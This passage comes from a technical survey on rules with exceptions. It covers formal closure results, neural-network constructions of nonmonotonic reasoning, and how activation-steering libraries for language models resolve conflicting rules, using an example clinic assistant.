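To apply "most specific wins" to a complete pattern, we start with all the rules whose bodies the pattern satisfies. We discard a rule if another of these rules extends its body, then predict the label on which the remaining rules agree. If no rule applies, we make no prediction.

A rule set has strict global exception closure if, for any two rules with opposite labels and compatible bodies, one body extends the other. Every potential conflict is then between a general rule and an exception to it. The test uses only the requirements listed in each body, so the penguin rule passes only if its body is "bird ∧ penguin".

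The theorem also requires that every rule decide at least one complete pattern. Its statement is then:

*For every complete pattern to which some rule applies, "most specific wins" predicts a label exactly when rational closure entails that label, exactly when lexicographic closure does, and exactly when System W does. If no rule applies, none of the four yields a label.*

Madzime and Meyer illustrate it with a chain of three rules:

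a → 1

a ∧ b → 0

a ∧ b ∧ c → 1

These are the clinic's rules R1 to R3, where a stands for "medical", b for "first aid", c for "pet" and 1 for "refuse". R1 overrides nothing and has exception depth 0. R2 overrides R1 and has depth 1, and R3 overrides R2 and has depth 2. In general, a rule has depth 0 if its body extends no body with the opposite label. Otherwise, its depth is one more than the greatest depth among the rules with the opposite label whose bodies it extends.

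The ranks in rational closure match these depths. In E₀, a is possible as long as b is false, so its rank is 0. But a ∧ b requires both labels at once, so the second and third rules pass into E₁. In E₁, a ∧ b is possible as long as c is false, so its rank is 1. Only the third rule passes into E₂, and a ∧ b ∧ c has rank 2.

| Pattern | Rules that apply | Prediction | Rank of the pattern | Rank with the other label |
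|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, not b, c | First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, not c | First and second | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a, b, c | All three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In each row, denying the predicted label raises the rank, so rational closure accepts the prediction. For the last pattern, label 1 breaks only the second rule, while label 0 breaks the first and third. The number of broken rules at ranks 2, 1 and 0 is 0, 1, 0 for label 1 and 1, 0, 1 for label 0. Lexicographic closure compares rank 2 first, so it chooses label 1. System W also chooses label 1, because at the top layer label 1 breaks no rules and label 0 breaks the third.

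The proof generalises this chain. Two most specific rules can't predict opposite labels for a pattern, because both bodies fit it and closure would make one rule extend the other. Now let k be the greatest depth among the rules that apply. Some most specific rule has depth k, and the opposite of the predicted label breaks it. The predicted label breaks no rule of depth k. If it did, that rule and the most specific one would have opposite labels and compatible bodies, so one would extend the other and be deeper, yet both have depth k. So at level k one label breaks a rule and the other doesn't, and since no deeper rule applies, this is enough for all three methods. Madzime and Meyer finish the proof by showing that depth equals rank in rational closure and, separately, that it gives the layers of System W.

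### When the condition fails

The rules a → 1 and b → 0 violate exception closure because something can have both features and neither rule's body extends the other's. In that case, neither "most specific wins" nor rational closure yields a label, but Madzime and Meyer call this agreement coincidental. Alice's five rules show why, since they also violate exception closure, yet lexicographic closure draws a conclusion from them that the other methods don't.

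A rule that never determines the output causes a different problem. Suppose a clinic refuses medical questions, answers them if the writer is an adult, and answers them if the writer is not an adult. This rule set has exception closure, and the most specific rule for a medical question is always to answer it. But "typically, refuse medical questions" can't be true if both kinds of medical question typically get an answer. In rational closure, "medical" therefore stays impossible at every stage and never receives a finite rank, and neither do the two exceptions. Madzime and Meyer repair this by deleting every rule that stricter opposing rules completely cover, and repeating until no such rule remains. The deletions don't change any predictions, because a deleted rule was never the most specific one for any pattern. After this pruning, an engineer only needs to check exception closure.

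The theorem covers only complete patterns, so if nobody knows whether b holds, falling back on the most specific rule known to apply may not match any of the three closures. The theorem also concerns a single label, so drowning, the loss of some second property, can't arise in it. R1, R2 and the phone-number rule together have two outputs, and rational closure did lose the number there. An engineer can avoid this by keeping a separate rule set for each output, because first-aid questions aren't exceptional in a set that contains only the phone-number rule.

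### Exception-closed rules learned from data

Madzime and Meyer also tested whether rule sets of this kind can predict well. They trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and extracted a rule from every leaf and from every earlier point where the majority label changed. Each later rule on a branch extends the earlier ones, and rules on different branches require opposite answers to some question, so exception closure holds automatically. They compared these rule sets with other methods on three public datasets. In each of ten rounds, they trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest.

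| Dataset | Exception-closed rules | Unrestricted decision tree | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 699 cases | 94.6% (13 rules, 8 exception pairs) | 95.7% (34 rules) | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| Mushrooms, 8,124 cases | 99.9% (14 rules, 8 exception pairs) | 100% (17 rules) | 100% | 99.96% |
| Bank marketing, 45,211 cases | 89.7% (38 rules, 6 exception pairs) | 86.7% (6,017 rules) | 89.5% | 90.0% |

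The percentages are accuracies. The bank result is less impressive than it looks, because 88.3% of the cases belong to one class, and a method that uses a single feature reached 89.3% with two rules. The exception-closed rules had the highest precision on the bank data (0.817, averaged over the two classes), but their recall was only 0.589 because they missed many cases of the rarer class. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.620, compared with 0.679 for the unrestricted tree and 0.696 for the neural network.

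The experiments show that requiring exception closure reduces accuracy only slightly on two of these datasets and makes the rule sets much shorter than an unrestricted tree on the third. They don't show how often rules written by people satisfy closure. A tree automatically satisfies closure because its branches divide the cases between them, whereas the clinic's staff wrote R4 and R5 about different features.

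## Proofs that networks can carry out reasoning with exceptions

A program can check a rule set for exception closure by reading the list of rules. A neural network has no such list, only units that switch one another on and off, but proofs published since 1991 show that these units can reason with exceptions if someone chooses their connections for that purpose. In these networks, one rule can override another by blocking or outweighing it, and an engineer can do either with steering vectors.

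### Conclusions as resting states

In *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) represent a piece of information as a pattern of minimum activities in a network whose neurons each have an activity between 0 and 1. To find out what follows from a pattern, they hold its neurons at or above those levels and let activity spread until nothing changes. The conclusions are the patterns that the final state contains.

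One of their examples has four neurons. Neuron 2 excites neuron 3, and neuron 4 inhibits neuron 3 more strongly. If we switch on neurons 1 and 2, neuron 3 comes on too, but it goes off again if we switch on neuron 4 as well. We could read neurons 1 and 2 as "medical", neuron 3 as "refuse" and neuron 4 as "first aid", which gives R1 with its exception.

A sensible reasoner should also be cumulative, meaning that adding one of its conclusions to its premises doesn't change the others. If the assistant infers that a writer is a parent, its answer shouldn't change when the writer adds "I'm his mother". Balkenius and Gärdenfors found a network that fails this test. Neurons 1 and 4 excite each other, so each implies the other. Neuron 1 also excites neuron 2, neuron 4 excites neuron 3, and neurons 2 and 3 strongly inhibit each other. When the network starts from neuron 1, neuron 2 comes on first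 and keeps neuron 3 off. When it starts from neuron 4, neuron 3 comes on first and keeps neuron 2 off.

They attribute the failure to plain addition of inputs, which lets a large inhibition block a smaller excitation. In "shunting" networks, excitation has less effect on a neuron that is already near its maximum, and inhibition has less effect on one near zero. When they simulated the same connections with shunting, both starting points led to the same state, with neuron 2 at 0.12 and neuron 3 at 0.71. Every shunting network they simulated was cumulative, but they had no proof that all shunting networks are. Steering vectors are also simply added to the residual stream, so a rule that acts at an early layer might block one that acts later in the same way.

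Blutner, in *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks*, proved cumulativity for networks that always reach a state of lowest energy. Energy is computed from the neurons' activities and connections, and it falls when, for example, two neurons that excite each other are both on. If every lowest-energy state containing the input s also contains t, adding t to the input leaves the set of lowest-energy states unchanged, so the conclusions stay the same. An ordinary network of this type can get stuck in a state whose energy is lower than that of its neighbours but not the lowest overall. Boltzmann machines add random noise that gradually fades, which helps them reach the lowest-energy state.

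### Connections that block connections

*Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* (Leitgeb, 2003) uses a simpler device, the inhibition net, in which every node is either on or off. An excitatory connection runs from one node to another, and an inhibitory connection runs from a node to an excitatory connection, which it blocks. A node is on exactly when the input switches it on or some active node has an unblocked excitatory connection to it. The connections have no weights, so extra excitation through a blocked connection can't overcome the block.

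Leitgeb's penguin net has four nodes, plus one that is always on and has no effect here. Node 1 connects to nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the connection from node 1 to node 2. The net represents "bird" as node 1, "flies" as nodes 1 and 2, "has wings" as nodes 1 and 3, and "penguin" as nodes 1 and 4. With "bird" as input, the net settles with nodes 1, 2 and 3 on, so the bird flies and has wings. With "penguin" as input, it settles with nodes 1, 3 and 4 on. "Does not fly" is represented by the nodes outside "flies", which are 3 and 4, and both are on, so the penguin doesn't fly. Node 4 blocks only the connection to node 2, so the penguin still has wings, a conclusion that doesn't follow under rational closure.

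R3 needs an extra node because inhibitory connections can block only excitatory connections. "First aid" can excite a helper node that blocks the connection from "medical" to "refuse", and "pet" can block the connection from "first aid" to the helper. For the burned hand, the helper is on and the network doesn't refuse. For the burned dog, the helper is off and R1's refusal returns, as it does with the nested gates g₁(1 − g₂(1 − g₃)).

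A net without loops has exactly one stable state for each input and reaches it from any starting state. Loops remove this guarantee. For example, the clinic's three message rules block one another in a circle. If a net of these rules starts with all three off, it switches them all on, then all off, and never settles. An engineer can avoid this by checking that no chain of blocking rules leads back to its start.

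### What the theorems cover

Leitgeb matched five classes of inhibition nets with five systems of reasoning for KLM's "typically" conditionals.

| System | Characteristic rule | Matching nets |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cumulativity, with basic rules such as "typically, if a then a" | Nets that settle in one state for every input that stands for a statement |
| CL | C, and if a implies b, b implies c, and so on back to a, then all of them imply one another | Nets without loops |
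| P | CL, and if a and b each imply c, so does "a or b" | Nets without loops, where adding meaningful nodes to the input may switch other meaningful nodes off but never on |
| CM | C, and any conclusion survives when we add premises | Nets without inhibitory connections |
| M | C, and if a implies b, then "not b" implies "not a" | Nets without inhibitory connections that also meet the conditions for P |

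Each match requires soundness, which means that every net in the class obeys the system's rules. It also requires completeness, which means that for any consistent set of conditionals closed under those rules, some net in the class draws exactly those inferences. Nets without inhibitory connections are monotonic, so exceptions in this family of networks depend on inhibition.

The Or rule, which P adds to CL, can fail even in very small networks. In another example from Balkenius and Gärdenfors, neurons 1 and 3 each excite neuron 4 more strongly than neuron 2 inhibits it. Input a (neurons 1 and 2) therefore switches on neuron 4, and so does input b (neurons 2 and 3). But "a or b" is the pattern the two inputs share, neuron 2 alone, which only inhibits neuron 4.

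Completeness guarantees that a suitable net exists, but the net may be impractically large. Leitgeb's proof for P builds a net with one node for every state of a logical model, each describing a whole situation. Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible situations. Other constructions give smaller nets for a particular list of rules.

### Turning a list of rules into weights

A logic program contains rules such as "it flies if it is a bird and not a penguin", where "not" means that the program can't derive the statement. Leitgeb proved that inhibition nets can be translated into such programs and vice versa, with blocked connections in place of "not". *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes a translation called CILP, which turns such a program into an ordinary neural network with weights and thresholds.

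CILP uses one hidden neuron for each rule. The neuron fires only if all the rule's positive conditions are true and all its negated conditions are false. An output neuron fires if at least one of the rules for its conclusion does. For the clinic, the hidden neurons could look like this:

| Rule | Medical | First aid | Pet | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | Refuse |
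| R2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1.5 | Answer |
| R3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2.5 | Refuse |

For the burned hand, the weighted sums are 0, 2 and 2, so only R2 exceeds its threshold. For the burned dog, they are 0, 1 and 3, so only R3 does. One pass is enough here because no rule's conclusion is another rule's condition. When one is, the network feeds its outputs back in as inputs until they stop changing. Besold and colleagues report that the network always reaches the program's unique stable model if the program is "acceptable", a technical condition that the circular message rules do not meet.

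These weights encode exceptions that someone has already written into R1 and R2. Besold and colleagues also represent exceptions with explicit priorities between rules, and they apply the method to norms. In one of their examples, regulations for holiday cottages require that there be no dog and no fence, but if there is a dog, there should be a fence. A dog creates an exception to the rule against fences, but the rule against dogs still applies and the owner is breaking it. The gate of the rule against fences should therefore close, while the gate of the rule against dogs should stay open.

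After the translation, engineers can train the network on examples and extract revised rules from it. Training changes the weights, so the original proof no longer guarantees that R2 overrides R1, and they have to check the extracted rules.

### Rules with prices

In *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (1991), Gadi Pinkas introduced penalty logic, which gives each rule a positive number as the penalty for breaking it. A situation's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for all the rules it breaks. A conclusion follows from some facts if it holds in every situation that has the lowest total penalty among those where the facts are true.

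Blutner's *Neural Networks, Penalty Logic and Optimality Theory* illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The robot receives a penalty of 5 for injuring a human, 2 for disobeying an order, and 1 for failing to protect itself. If a man orders the robot to kill his wife, the penalty is 5 for obeying and 2 for disobeying, so the robot should disobey. But penalties add up, so if three people gave the order and each order counted as a separate rule with a penalty of 2, the penalty for disobeying would be 6 and the robot should kill her.

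To turn such rules into a network, we represent each basic statement by a neuron with activity 0 or 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a and b" becomes the product ab. The energy is the sum of each rule's price times the expression that equals 1 when the rule is broken. With prices of 1, 2 and 4 for R1, R2 and R3, it is

E = m(1 − r) + 2mfr + 4mfp(1 − r)

where m stands for "medical", f for "first aid", p for "pet" and r for "refuse". For the burned hand this reduces to 1 + r, which is lowest when r = 0, so the assistant answers. For the burned dog it reduces to 5 − 3r, which is lowest when r = 1, so it refuses. Connections normally link only two neurons, so products of three or more require extra hidden neurons.

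Pinkas showed that every symmetric network, in which two neurons affect each other equally, can be described in penalty logic, and that every set of rules with penalties has a corresponding network. His *Representation and Learning of Propositional Knowledge in Symmetric Connectionist Networks* (1991) adds efficient algorithms for translating in both directions and a procedure for learning the rules from examples. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) encodes logical rules in restricted Boltzmann machines, where some rules can have a higher priority or a penalty based on confidence in them.

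The penalties for breaking rules have to grow exponentially if each rule is to prevail over any number of lower rules. Blutner notes that each penalty must be at most half the next higher one. The linguists Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky found strict rankings of this kind, in which each constraint outweighs all the weaker ones combined, in the sound patterns of languages. Blutner reports that there are only vague ideas about why a network would have weights like these.

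### Blocking or outweighing

None of these papers works out what such weights would cost in steering, but we can derive it. Suppose that several rules add or subtract multiples of one vector of length 1, and that each rule must beat all lower rules combined by a margin m. The strengths are then

s₁ = m

s₂ = m + s₁ = 2m

s₃ = m + s₁ + s₂ = 4m

s₄ = m + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 8m

and the strength keeps doubling with each further rule. If four rules agree, they push with 15m, although m is supposed to be enough. With inhibition, every rule can have strength m, because the highest active rule closes the gates of all the rules below it.

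| Rules that fire | Push with weighting | Push with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 alone | 8m | m |
| Rule 4 against the other three | m | m |
| All four in agreement | 15m | m |

If the margin is R1's earlier strength of 4, four agreeing rules would push with a combined strength of 60. With 40 rules that can all fire together, the top rule would need a strength of about 550 billion times the margin. Such large strengths are a serious drawback because strong steering can make a model's output incoherent.

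A chain of exceptions can use smaller strengths if its gates are reliable. R3 opposes R2 but agrees with R1, so R1 adds to R3's strength against R2. If each rule in a chain opposes the one before it and all the lower rules always fire too, strengths of m, 2m, 2m and 2m are enough. But if R1's gate fails to fire on a question about a burned dog, R2 and R3 cancel out. Doubling the strength with each rule prevents this because it works for every combination of lower rules that might fire.

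Weighting is also sensitive to partly open gates. If rule 4's gate is at 0.8, it contributes 6.4m and loses to three fully active opposing rules, which together contribute 7m. With inhibition, the same gate value reduces rule 3 to 0.2m, while rule 3 still closes the gates of rules 1 and 2, so rule 4 wins with 0.8m against 0.2m.

Inhibition may need a blocking link for every pair of opposed rules, whereas weighting needs only one number per rule. The order of computation also matters. Leitgeb's nets keep updating under a constant input, so a block can take effect after the connection has already been active. But a language model goes through its layers only once per token, so a gate computed at layer 20 can't stop a vector that was added at layer 10. The engineer therefore has to compute the relevant gates before any of the rules act.

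### Networks with behaviour of their own

The proofs concern networks built to carry out the rules. In an inhibition net, only the input and the designer's connections can switch on "refuse", so blocking those connections is enough to prevent a refusal. A language model may still refuse because of its training after R1's gate is closed, so the theorems don't guarantee that a steered model will follow the clinic's rules, even if every gate works perfectly.

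The model's own tendencies also increase the rule strengths that weighting requires. Suppose they push by up to b towards or away from refusal, depending on the question. The margin m must then exceed b, so the fourth rule needs a strength of more than 8b. With inhibition, a strength slightly above b is enough.

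## What existing rule systems do when several rules fire

Few published rule systems for language models let one rule block another or set the rules' strengths so that the right one prevails. In Conditional Activation Steering (Lee et al.), every rule whose condition holds adds its vector, and the outcome depends on the sum. Other systems don't define an order among the actions of different rules, or accept only one activation rule at a time.

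### Conditional Activation Steering with one rule

Lee and colleagues compare an activation with its projection onto a condition vector, after passing the projection through the function tanh, which squeezes large numbers towards 1 or −1, to make the test more predictable. Their automatic search picks the layer, the threshold, and whether the similarity must be above or below that threshold. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, it picked a similarity below 0.048 at layer 7 as the sign of a harmful prompt. Two conditions of this form at the same layer can always hold together, because a space of thousands of dimensions contains directions nearly perpendicular to both condition vectors. Geometry therefore can't rule out a conflict between them, although it sometimes can for the caps that Liu and colleagues studied.

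The single-rule results are from 2024 and are for models that are now old. The rule was "if the prompt is harmful, refuse", tested on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts | Refusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

One gate can thus separate two very different kinds of prompt. But with only one rule, there can be no conflict, so these figures aren't evidence about how to prioritize rules.

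Lee and colleagues also built conditions using "or" and "not". An "or" condition is met if any of several similarities passes its own threshold, so one rule can cover hate speech and legal opinions. A "not" condition keeps the same vector and threshold but reverses the comparison, so it selects the prompts that the original condition left out. With a reversed health condition, for example, a model refuses everything except health questions. This approach also worked on kinds of prompt that the researchers hadn't used to build the vectors, such as gambling and malware.

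Reversal worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differs more in meaning from the other categories. An exception to R1 needs the condition "not first aid", and first-aid questions closely resemble other medical questions, so the clinic's gate will probably be less reliable than the one for hate speech.

Lee and colleagues also combined rules that add refusal with rules that remove it. They found that removing refusal from some categories can weaken the refusal added to others, and they suggest that the conditions conflict.

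### Two satisfied rules in the code

Lee, in *activation_steering*, the library that IBM hosts alongside the paper, lets an engineer number the conditions C1, C2 and so on, number the behaviours B1, B2 and so on, and write rules such as "if C1 then B1". At each layer that has conditions or behaviours, the software takes these steps:

1. The function `_process_multi_conditions` tests the conditions assigned to the layer and stores whether each one holds.
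2. The function `_apply_multi_behaviors` goes through the rules in the order of the list. Whenever a rule's condition holds and its behaviour belongs to the layer, the function adds the behaviour's vector.
3. The model's own layer processes the result.

The second function adds the vectors of every satisfied rule, so the order of the list makes no difference. It has no priority setting, and it doesn't compare conditions for specificity or check whether two vectors oppose each other. An engineer can replace addition with another operation for which order might matter, but that operation then applies to every behaviour.

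A rule can't refer to another rule, so R2 can't switch R1 off and can override it only by pushing harder in the opposite direction. This restriction also prevents rules from forming a circle of exceptions.

Logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can give it different strengths. When C1 and C2 both hold, "if C1 or C2 then B1" adds B1's vector once, while the pair "if C1 then B1" and "if C2 then B1" adds it twice.

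The function that reads the rules handles only simple combinations:

| Rule | When it fires |
|---|---|
| if C1 and C2 then B1 | Both conditions hold |
| if C1 or C2 then B1 | At least one condition holds |
| if C1 and C2 or C3 then B1 | Any one of the three holds |
| if C1 and not C2 then B1 | Never |
| if C1 or not C2 then B1 | C1 or C2 holds |

The function treats "not" as the name of a condition that never holds. If an engineer writes R1 in this notation as "if medical and not first aid, refuse", the rule never fires and the function raises no error.

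The engineer can avoid this by defining C3 from the same first-aid vector as C2, with the comparison reversed, and writing "if C1 and C3 then B1". This is Reiter and Criscuolo's repair to the bird rule, and it has the same drawback, because the engineer must edit R1 again for each new exception.

The reversed condition is a true opposite only if the engineer tests it at a single layer. With two layers, the software stores a "yes" if the test succeeds at either one, so a question that scores high at one layer and low at the other counts as both first aid and not first aid.

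The direction of the comparison is also easy to get wrong, because the library's documentation contradicts its code. According to the documentation, the setting "larger" activates a rule when the similarity is larger than the threshold, but in the code the rule fires when the threshold is larger than the similarity. An engineer who followed the documentation to write a rule for refusing medical questions could end up with an assistant that answers them and refuses everything else.

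### When the software reads the conditions

Lee and colleagues write that a condition can respond to the prompt or to text the model has generated. However, the code tests conditions only on the first pass through the model, when the model reads the prompt, and keeps the results for the rest of the reply. If the assistant starts giving medical advice halfway through an answer about opening hours, R1 won't fire.

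By default, the test uses the average activation over all tokens in the prompt. In a long message about a burn, the one sentence that mentions a dog may hardly change the average, so R3 may not fire. The library's `respond` function resets its internal state after each reply unless the engineer turns this off. Without a reset, the previous question's rules would carry over to the next question.

Within a layer, the software tests the conditions before it adds any vectors, so a rule can't affect conditions at the layer where it acts, but it can affect those at later layers. Suppose R1 has its condition at layer 7 and adds refusal at layer 10, while R2, an exception to R1, has its condition at layer 12. R2's condition is tested on activations that R1 has pushed towards refusal. If this push keeps the condition from being met, the exception doesn't apply.

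An engineer can avoid this by using the `apply_behavior_on_first_call` setting to delay all the vectors until after the first pass. Every condition then reads unedited activations. But that pass also produces the first token of the reply, so the first token is unsteered, and a reply that opens with "Sure" may be hard to turn into a refusal.

It is probably better to place every condition at an earlier layer than every action. One of the library's worked examples searches for conditions in layers 1 to 14 and steers from layer 15 onwards. The layer code doesn't enforce this order, so an engineer has to check it whenever the clinic adds a rule.

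Rules can also weaken each other, even when their vectors are perpendicular, through an optional step that returns an activation to its original length after steering. Suppose the activation has length 10 and R1 adds a perpendicular refusal vector of length 4. After rescaling, 3.7 of the 4 units remain. If an unrelated rule also adds a vector of length 10, perpendicular to both the activation and the refusal vector, only 2.7 units remain. The step is off by default when an engineer sets up several rules.

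### From code to behaviour

The code shows what the software adds to the activations, but not how often two conditions hold at once on real questions or what the model then writes. It allows at least two explanations for the weakened refusals that Lee and colleagues observed. Two rules' conditions may hold on the same prompt, so that their opposite vectors cancel. For example, a question about whether it is legal to pick a lock might trigger a rule that adds refusal for legal opinions and a rule that removes it for crime. One rule's edit may also change the activations that another rule's condition reads.

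Refusal rates for whole categories can't distinguish these explanations. The library can log each similarity and each satisfied rule, though logging is off by default. An engineer could turn it on, record which conditions hold on a few hundred real questions, then repeat the run with the vectors delayed and see which conditions change.

The library has also changed since the paper was published. In July 2025 its maintainers fixed a bug in one method of extracting vectors, and in August they made a different method the default because its results are closer to the paper's. An engineer repeating an experiment from the paper should therefore record the library version and extraction method as well as the rules.

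### Rules over what the model is doing

Lee and colleagues' conditions describe whole categories of prompt. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines rules over smaller units called cognitive elements. Each is something the model is doing or reasoning about, such as making a threat, posing as a human or telling someone to click a link.

For each element, they collect short example texts and ask the model to revise them while thinking about the element. They record the attention blocks' outputs at several neighbouring layers and train a classifier on these outputs. For every new token, the classifier gives each element its own probability, so several elements can be active at once. In their comparison, the classifier detected 95.5% of true cases on average using attention outputs and 82.3% using feed-forward network outputs.

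Rozenfeld and colleagues write rules that join elements with "and", "or" and "not". For example, their rule against phishing tells the system to refuse if the model is creating content *and* that content tells someone to click a link, grant access *or* give personal information. Engineers can change such a rule without retraining the classifier, provided the classifier already covers the elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues also want organisations to share rules, as security teams do with rules for detecting attacks. Sharing would save work, but it would also combine rules that were written without considering each other's exceptions.

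The elements of a rule need not appear on the same token. At each step, the system counts an element as present if it appeared anywhere in a window of the last N tokens. In the experiments, this window usually covers the whole conversation.

This makes exceptions hard to handle. Suppose the clinic writes R1 as "stop if medical and not first aid". If the reply turns to medicine at the fifth token and to first aid at the twentieth, R1 fires at the fifth and ends the reply before the exception appears. R1 can also fail to fire when it should. If someone asks about a burn and then about statins, "first aid" is still in the window, so R1 doesn't fire on the statin question.

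A shorter window would let R1 apply to the question about statins. But during a long answer about the burn, "first aid" might drop out of the window while "medical" remains, and R1 would cut off an answer that R2 permits. The clinic could instead check the question for both elements before the reply begins, and clear the results when the person changes the subject.

When a rule fires, the system can do one of three things:

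- interject, which stops the model;
- override, which replaces the output with a prewritten response;
- mitigate, which steers the activations.

Rozenfeld and colleagues define when each rule fires and what action it triggers, but not which action takes priority when several rules fire. If one rule triggers a stop and another a prewritten response at the same token, an engineer has to choose between them. If the stop rule fires at an earlier token, it prevails even if the later rule is more specific. Two prewritten responses conflict in the same way as R4 and R5, and neither obviously takes priority.

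Their tests measure whether the system detects violations. They don't test the resulting actions, arguing that other researchers have already established methods for stopping, replacing and steering outputs. That is reasonable for a single rule, but those methods don't determine which action to take when two rules call for different ones.

In 54% of the malicious dialogues that the system detected, some tokens had more than one active element. Rozenfeld and colleagues present this as evidence that a classifier trained on one element at a time can recognise several together. The figure doesn't measure how often rules conflict, because a single phishing rule may need two elements to fire. It is also based on the classifier's own output, so by itself it doesn't show how many of the overlapping elements were really present.

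### A toolkit that accepts one activation rule

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM toolkit that combines four kinds of steering method. Input methods change the prompt, structural methods change the model's weights or architecture, state methods change its activations or attention, and output methods change how it chooses tokens.

According to IBM's *Core*, the documentation of the toolkit's central code, the software prepares structural methods first, then state, input and output methods, regardless of the order in which the user lists them. IBM's *Steering Pipelines* explains that steering vectors should fit the model as it is after any structural change. During a reply, the input method first adapts the prompt, then the state method attaches to the layers, and finally the output method generates the text.

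These orders let each method work on what the earlier ones produced, but they don't determine which instruction the model follows. Suppose the clinic puts "answer first-aid questions" in the prompt and adds R1's refusal vector to the activations. R1 acts after the input method has adapted the prompt, but whether the assistant answers still depends on how strongly the prompt and the vector each affect the model.

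The toolkit avoids conflicts between activation rules by allowing at most one method of each kind, so adding a second state method causes an error. IBM's *CAST* documents a version of Conditional Activation Steering that takes one condition vector and one behaviour vector. The clinic therefore can't load R1 and R2 as two separate rules. IBM describes support for several methods of one kind as "under active development", and its developers will have to decide how the methods combine.

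Until then, an engineer can put all of the clinic's rules into one custom state method. Miehling and colleagues divide activation steering into four components: one learns the vector, one selects the layer, one changes the activation, and a gate controls whether the change is made at each step. They built three existing methods from these components, all with a gate that is always open. A custom gate could instead work out which of the clinic's rules prevails before the software adds any vector, but the engineer would have to supply the priorities.

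Miehling and colleagues combined two methods on a test of truthfulness, using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One method increased the model's attention to the instruction to be truthful, and the other searched possible continuations for better ones. Together they could balance truthfulness and informativeness better than either did alone. Both methods served the same aim, so the result is evidence that they can cooperate, but not that one can override the other.

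A separate test varied the strength of the attention method while the model followed instructions such as "do not use any commas". The best strengths were around 10 to 15. Beyond that, the answers got worse and the model followed the instructions less well. This method doesn't add vectors, but the result suggests that making the preferred rule ever stronger is a poor way to settle priorities.

### Comparing conditions with each other

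Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, documents rules based on features, which are patterns in a model's activations that people can search for by description. When certain features pass a threshold, a rule can change other features, stop the reply, or run the engineer's own code. In Goodfire's example, the model talks like a pirate whenever its "whales" feature exceeds 0.75.

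An engineer can write an exception directly into such a condition, such as "medical above 0.5 and first aid below 0.3". A question that scores 0.4 for first aid then doesn't trigger R1. If R2 requires a first-aid score above 0.5, the question doesn't trigger R2 either, and the model falls back on its ordinary behaviour. The clinic would have to decide whether it wants this gap.

Goodfire also lets a condition compare two features. A rule that compared the science score with the mathematics score would have sent Liu and colleagues' question about quantum tunnelling to the science model instead of the mathematics model. For the ten-year-old's question, the clinic could apply R4 only if "child" scores higher than "dosage", and R5 only if it scores lower.

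This prevents R4 and R5 from firing together, but the rule with the higher score isn't necessarily the one that should apply. The two features may use different scales, and childish spelling throughout a message could score higher than a single, clearly written dose. The comparison is easier to defend when both scores are calibrated estimates of the same kind of thing, such as a question's subject.

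The documentation gives no order for rules that fire together. If one rule sets the pirate feature to 0.4 and another sets it to 0.9, the second value might replace the first, or the two might add up. The software could still apply the rules in a fixed, undocumented order. An engineer can test this by running both rules on the same prompt in each order and comparing the replies with those from each rule alone.

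## Experiments with several steering vectors at once

Researchers have measured how adding several steering vectors at once affects a model's output, and they have proposed several fixes for the problems this causes. But they have mostly tested traits that can appear together in one answer, such as a formal tone and bullet points, rather than a rule and its exception.

### Two tests of plain addition

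Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences, including rhyme, emojis and a formal tone. They used two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first tuned each vector alone at layers 16 and 20, looking for the strongest trait expression that kept the text's coherence at 75 or more out of 100, as scored by another language model. Then they combined vectors in four ways:

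- **Different layers:** each vector keeps its own layer and strength. If both were tuned to the same layer, the second moves down one layer.
- **Orthogonalised:** they remove the part of the second vector that points along the first, then add the two.
- **Tuned mean:** they average the two vectors after multiplying each by its own strength.
- **Unit norm:** they rescale every vector to length 1, average them, and multiply the result by one shared strength.

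The orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods apply only when both vectors were tuned to the same layer. Otherwise they are the same as using different layers.

| Method | Qwen: fall in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: fall in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
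| Unit norm, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The falls in trait expression are measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with each vector used alone. Expression fell by at least 15 points with every method, and only the unit-norm methods kept the text above the coherence threshold. One trait often dominated, as when Qwen's two traits averaged 63.0 and 49.7 with unit norm at layer 20. When Subbiah and her co-authors combined up to four traits in emails and summaries, expression fell further with each added trait, and with four traits, most methods no longer produced them at all.

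There are probably two separate causes. Tuning set each vector to the strongest effect that coherence allowed, so adding a second vector at full strength easily pushes the model past that limit. Averaging, by contrast, weakens each vector. In the unit-norm method, the shared strength was twice the average length of a steering vector, so each of two vectors contributed about one average length, and each of four contributed about half that. This would explain why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added traits with this method.

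Raising the strength again has a drawback, even if the vectors don't overlap. Four perpendicular vectors, each applied at strength s, move the activation a distance of 2s, twice as far as the vector for one trait would.

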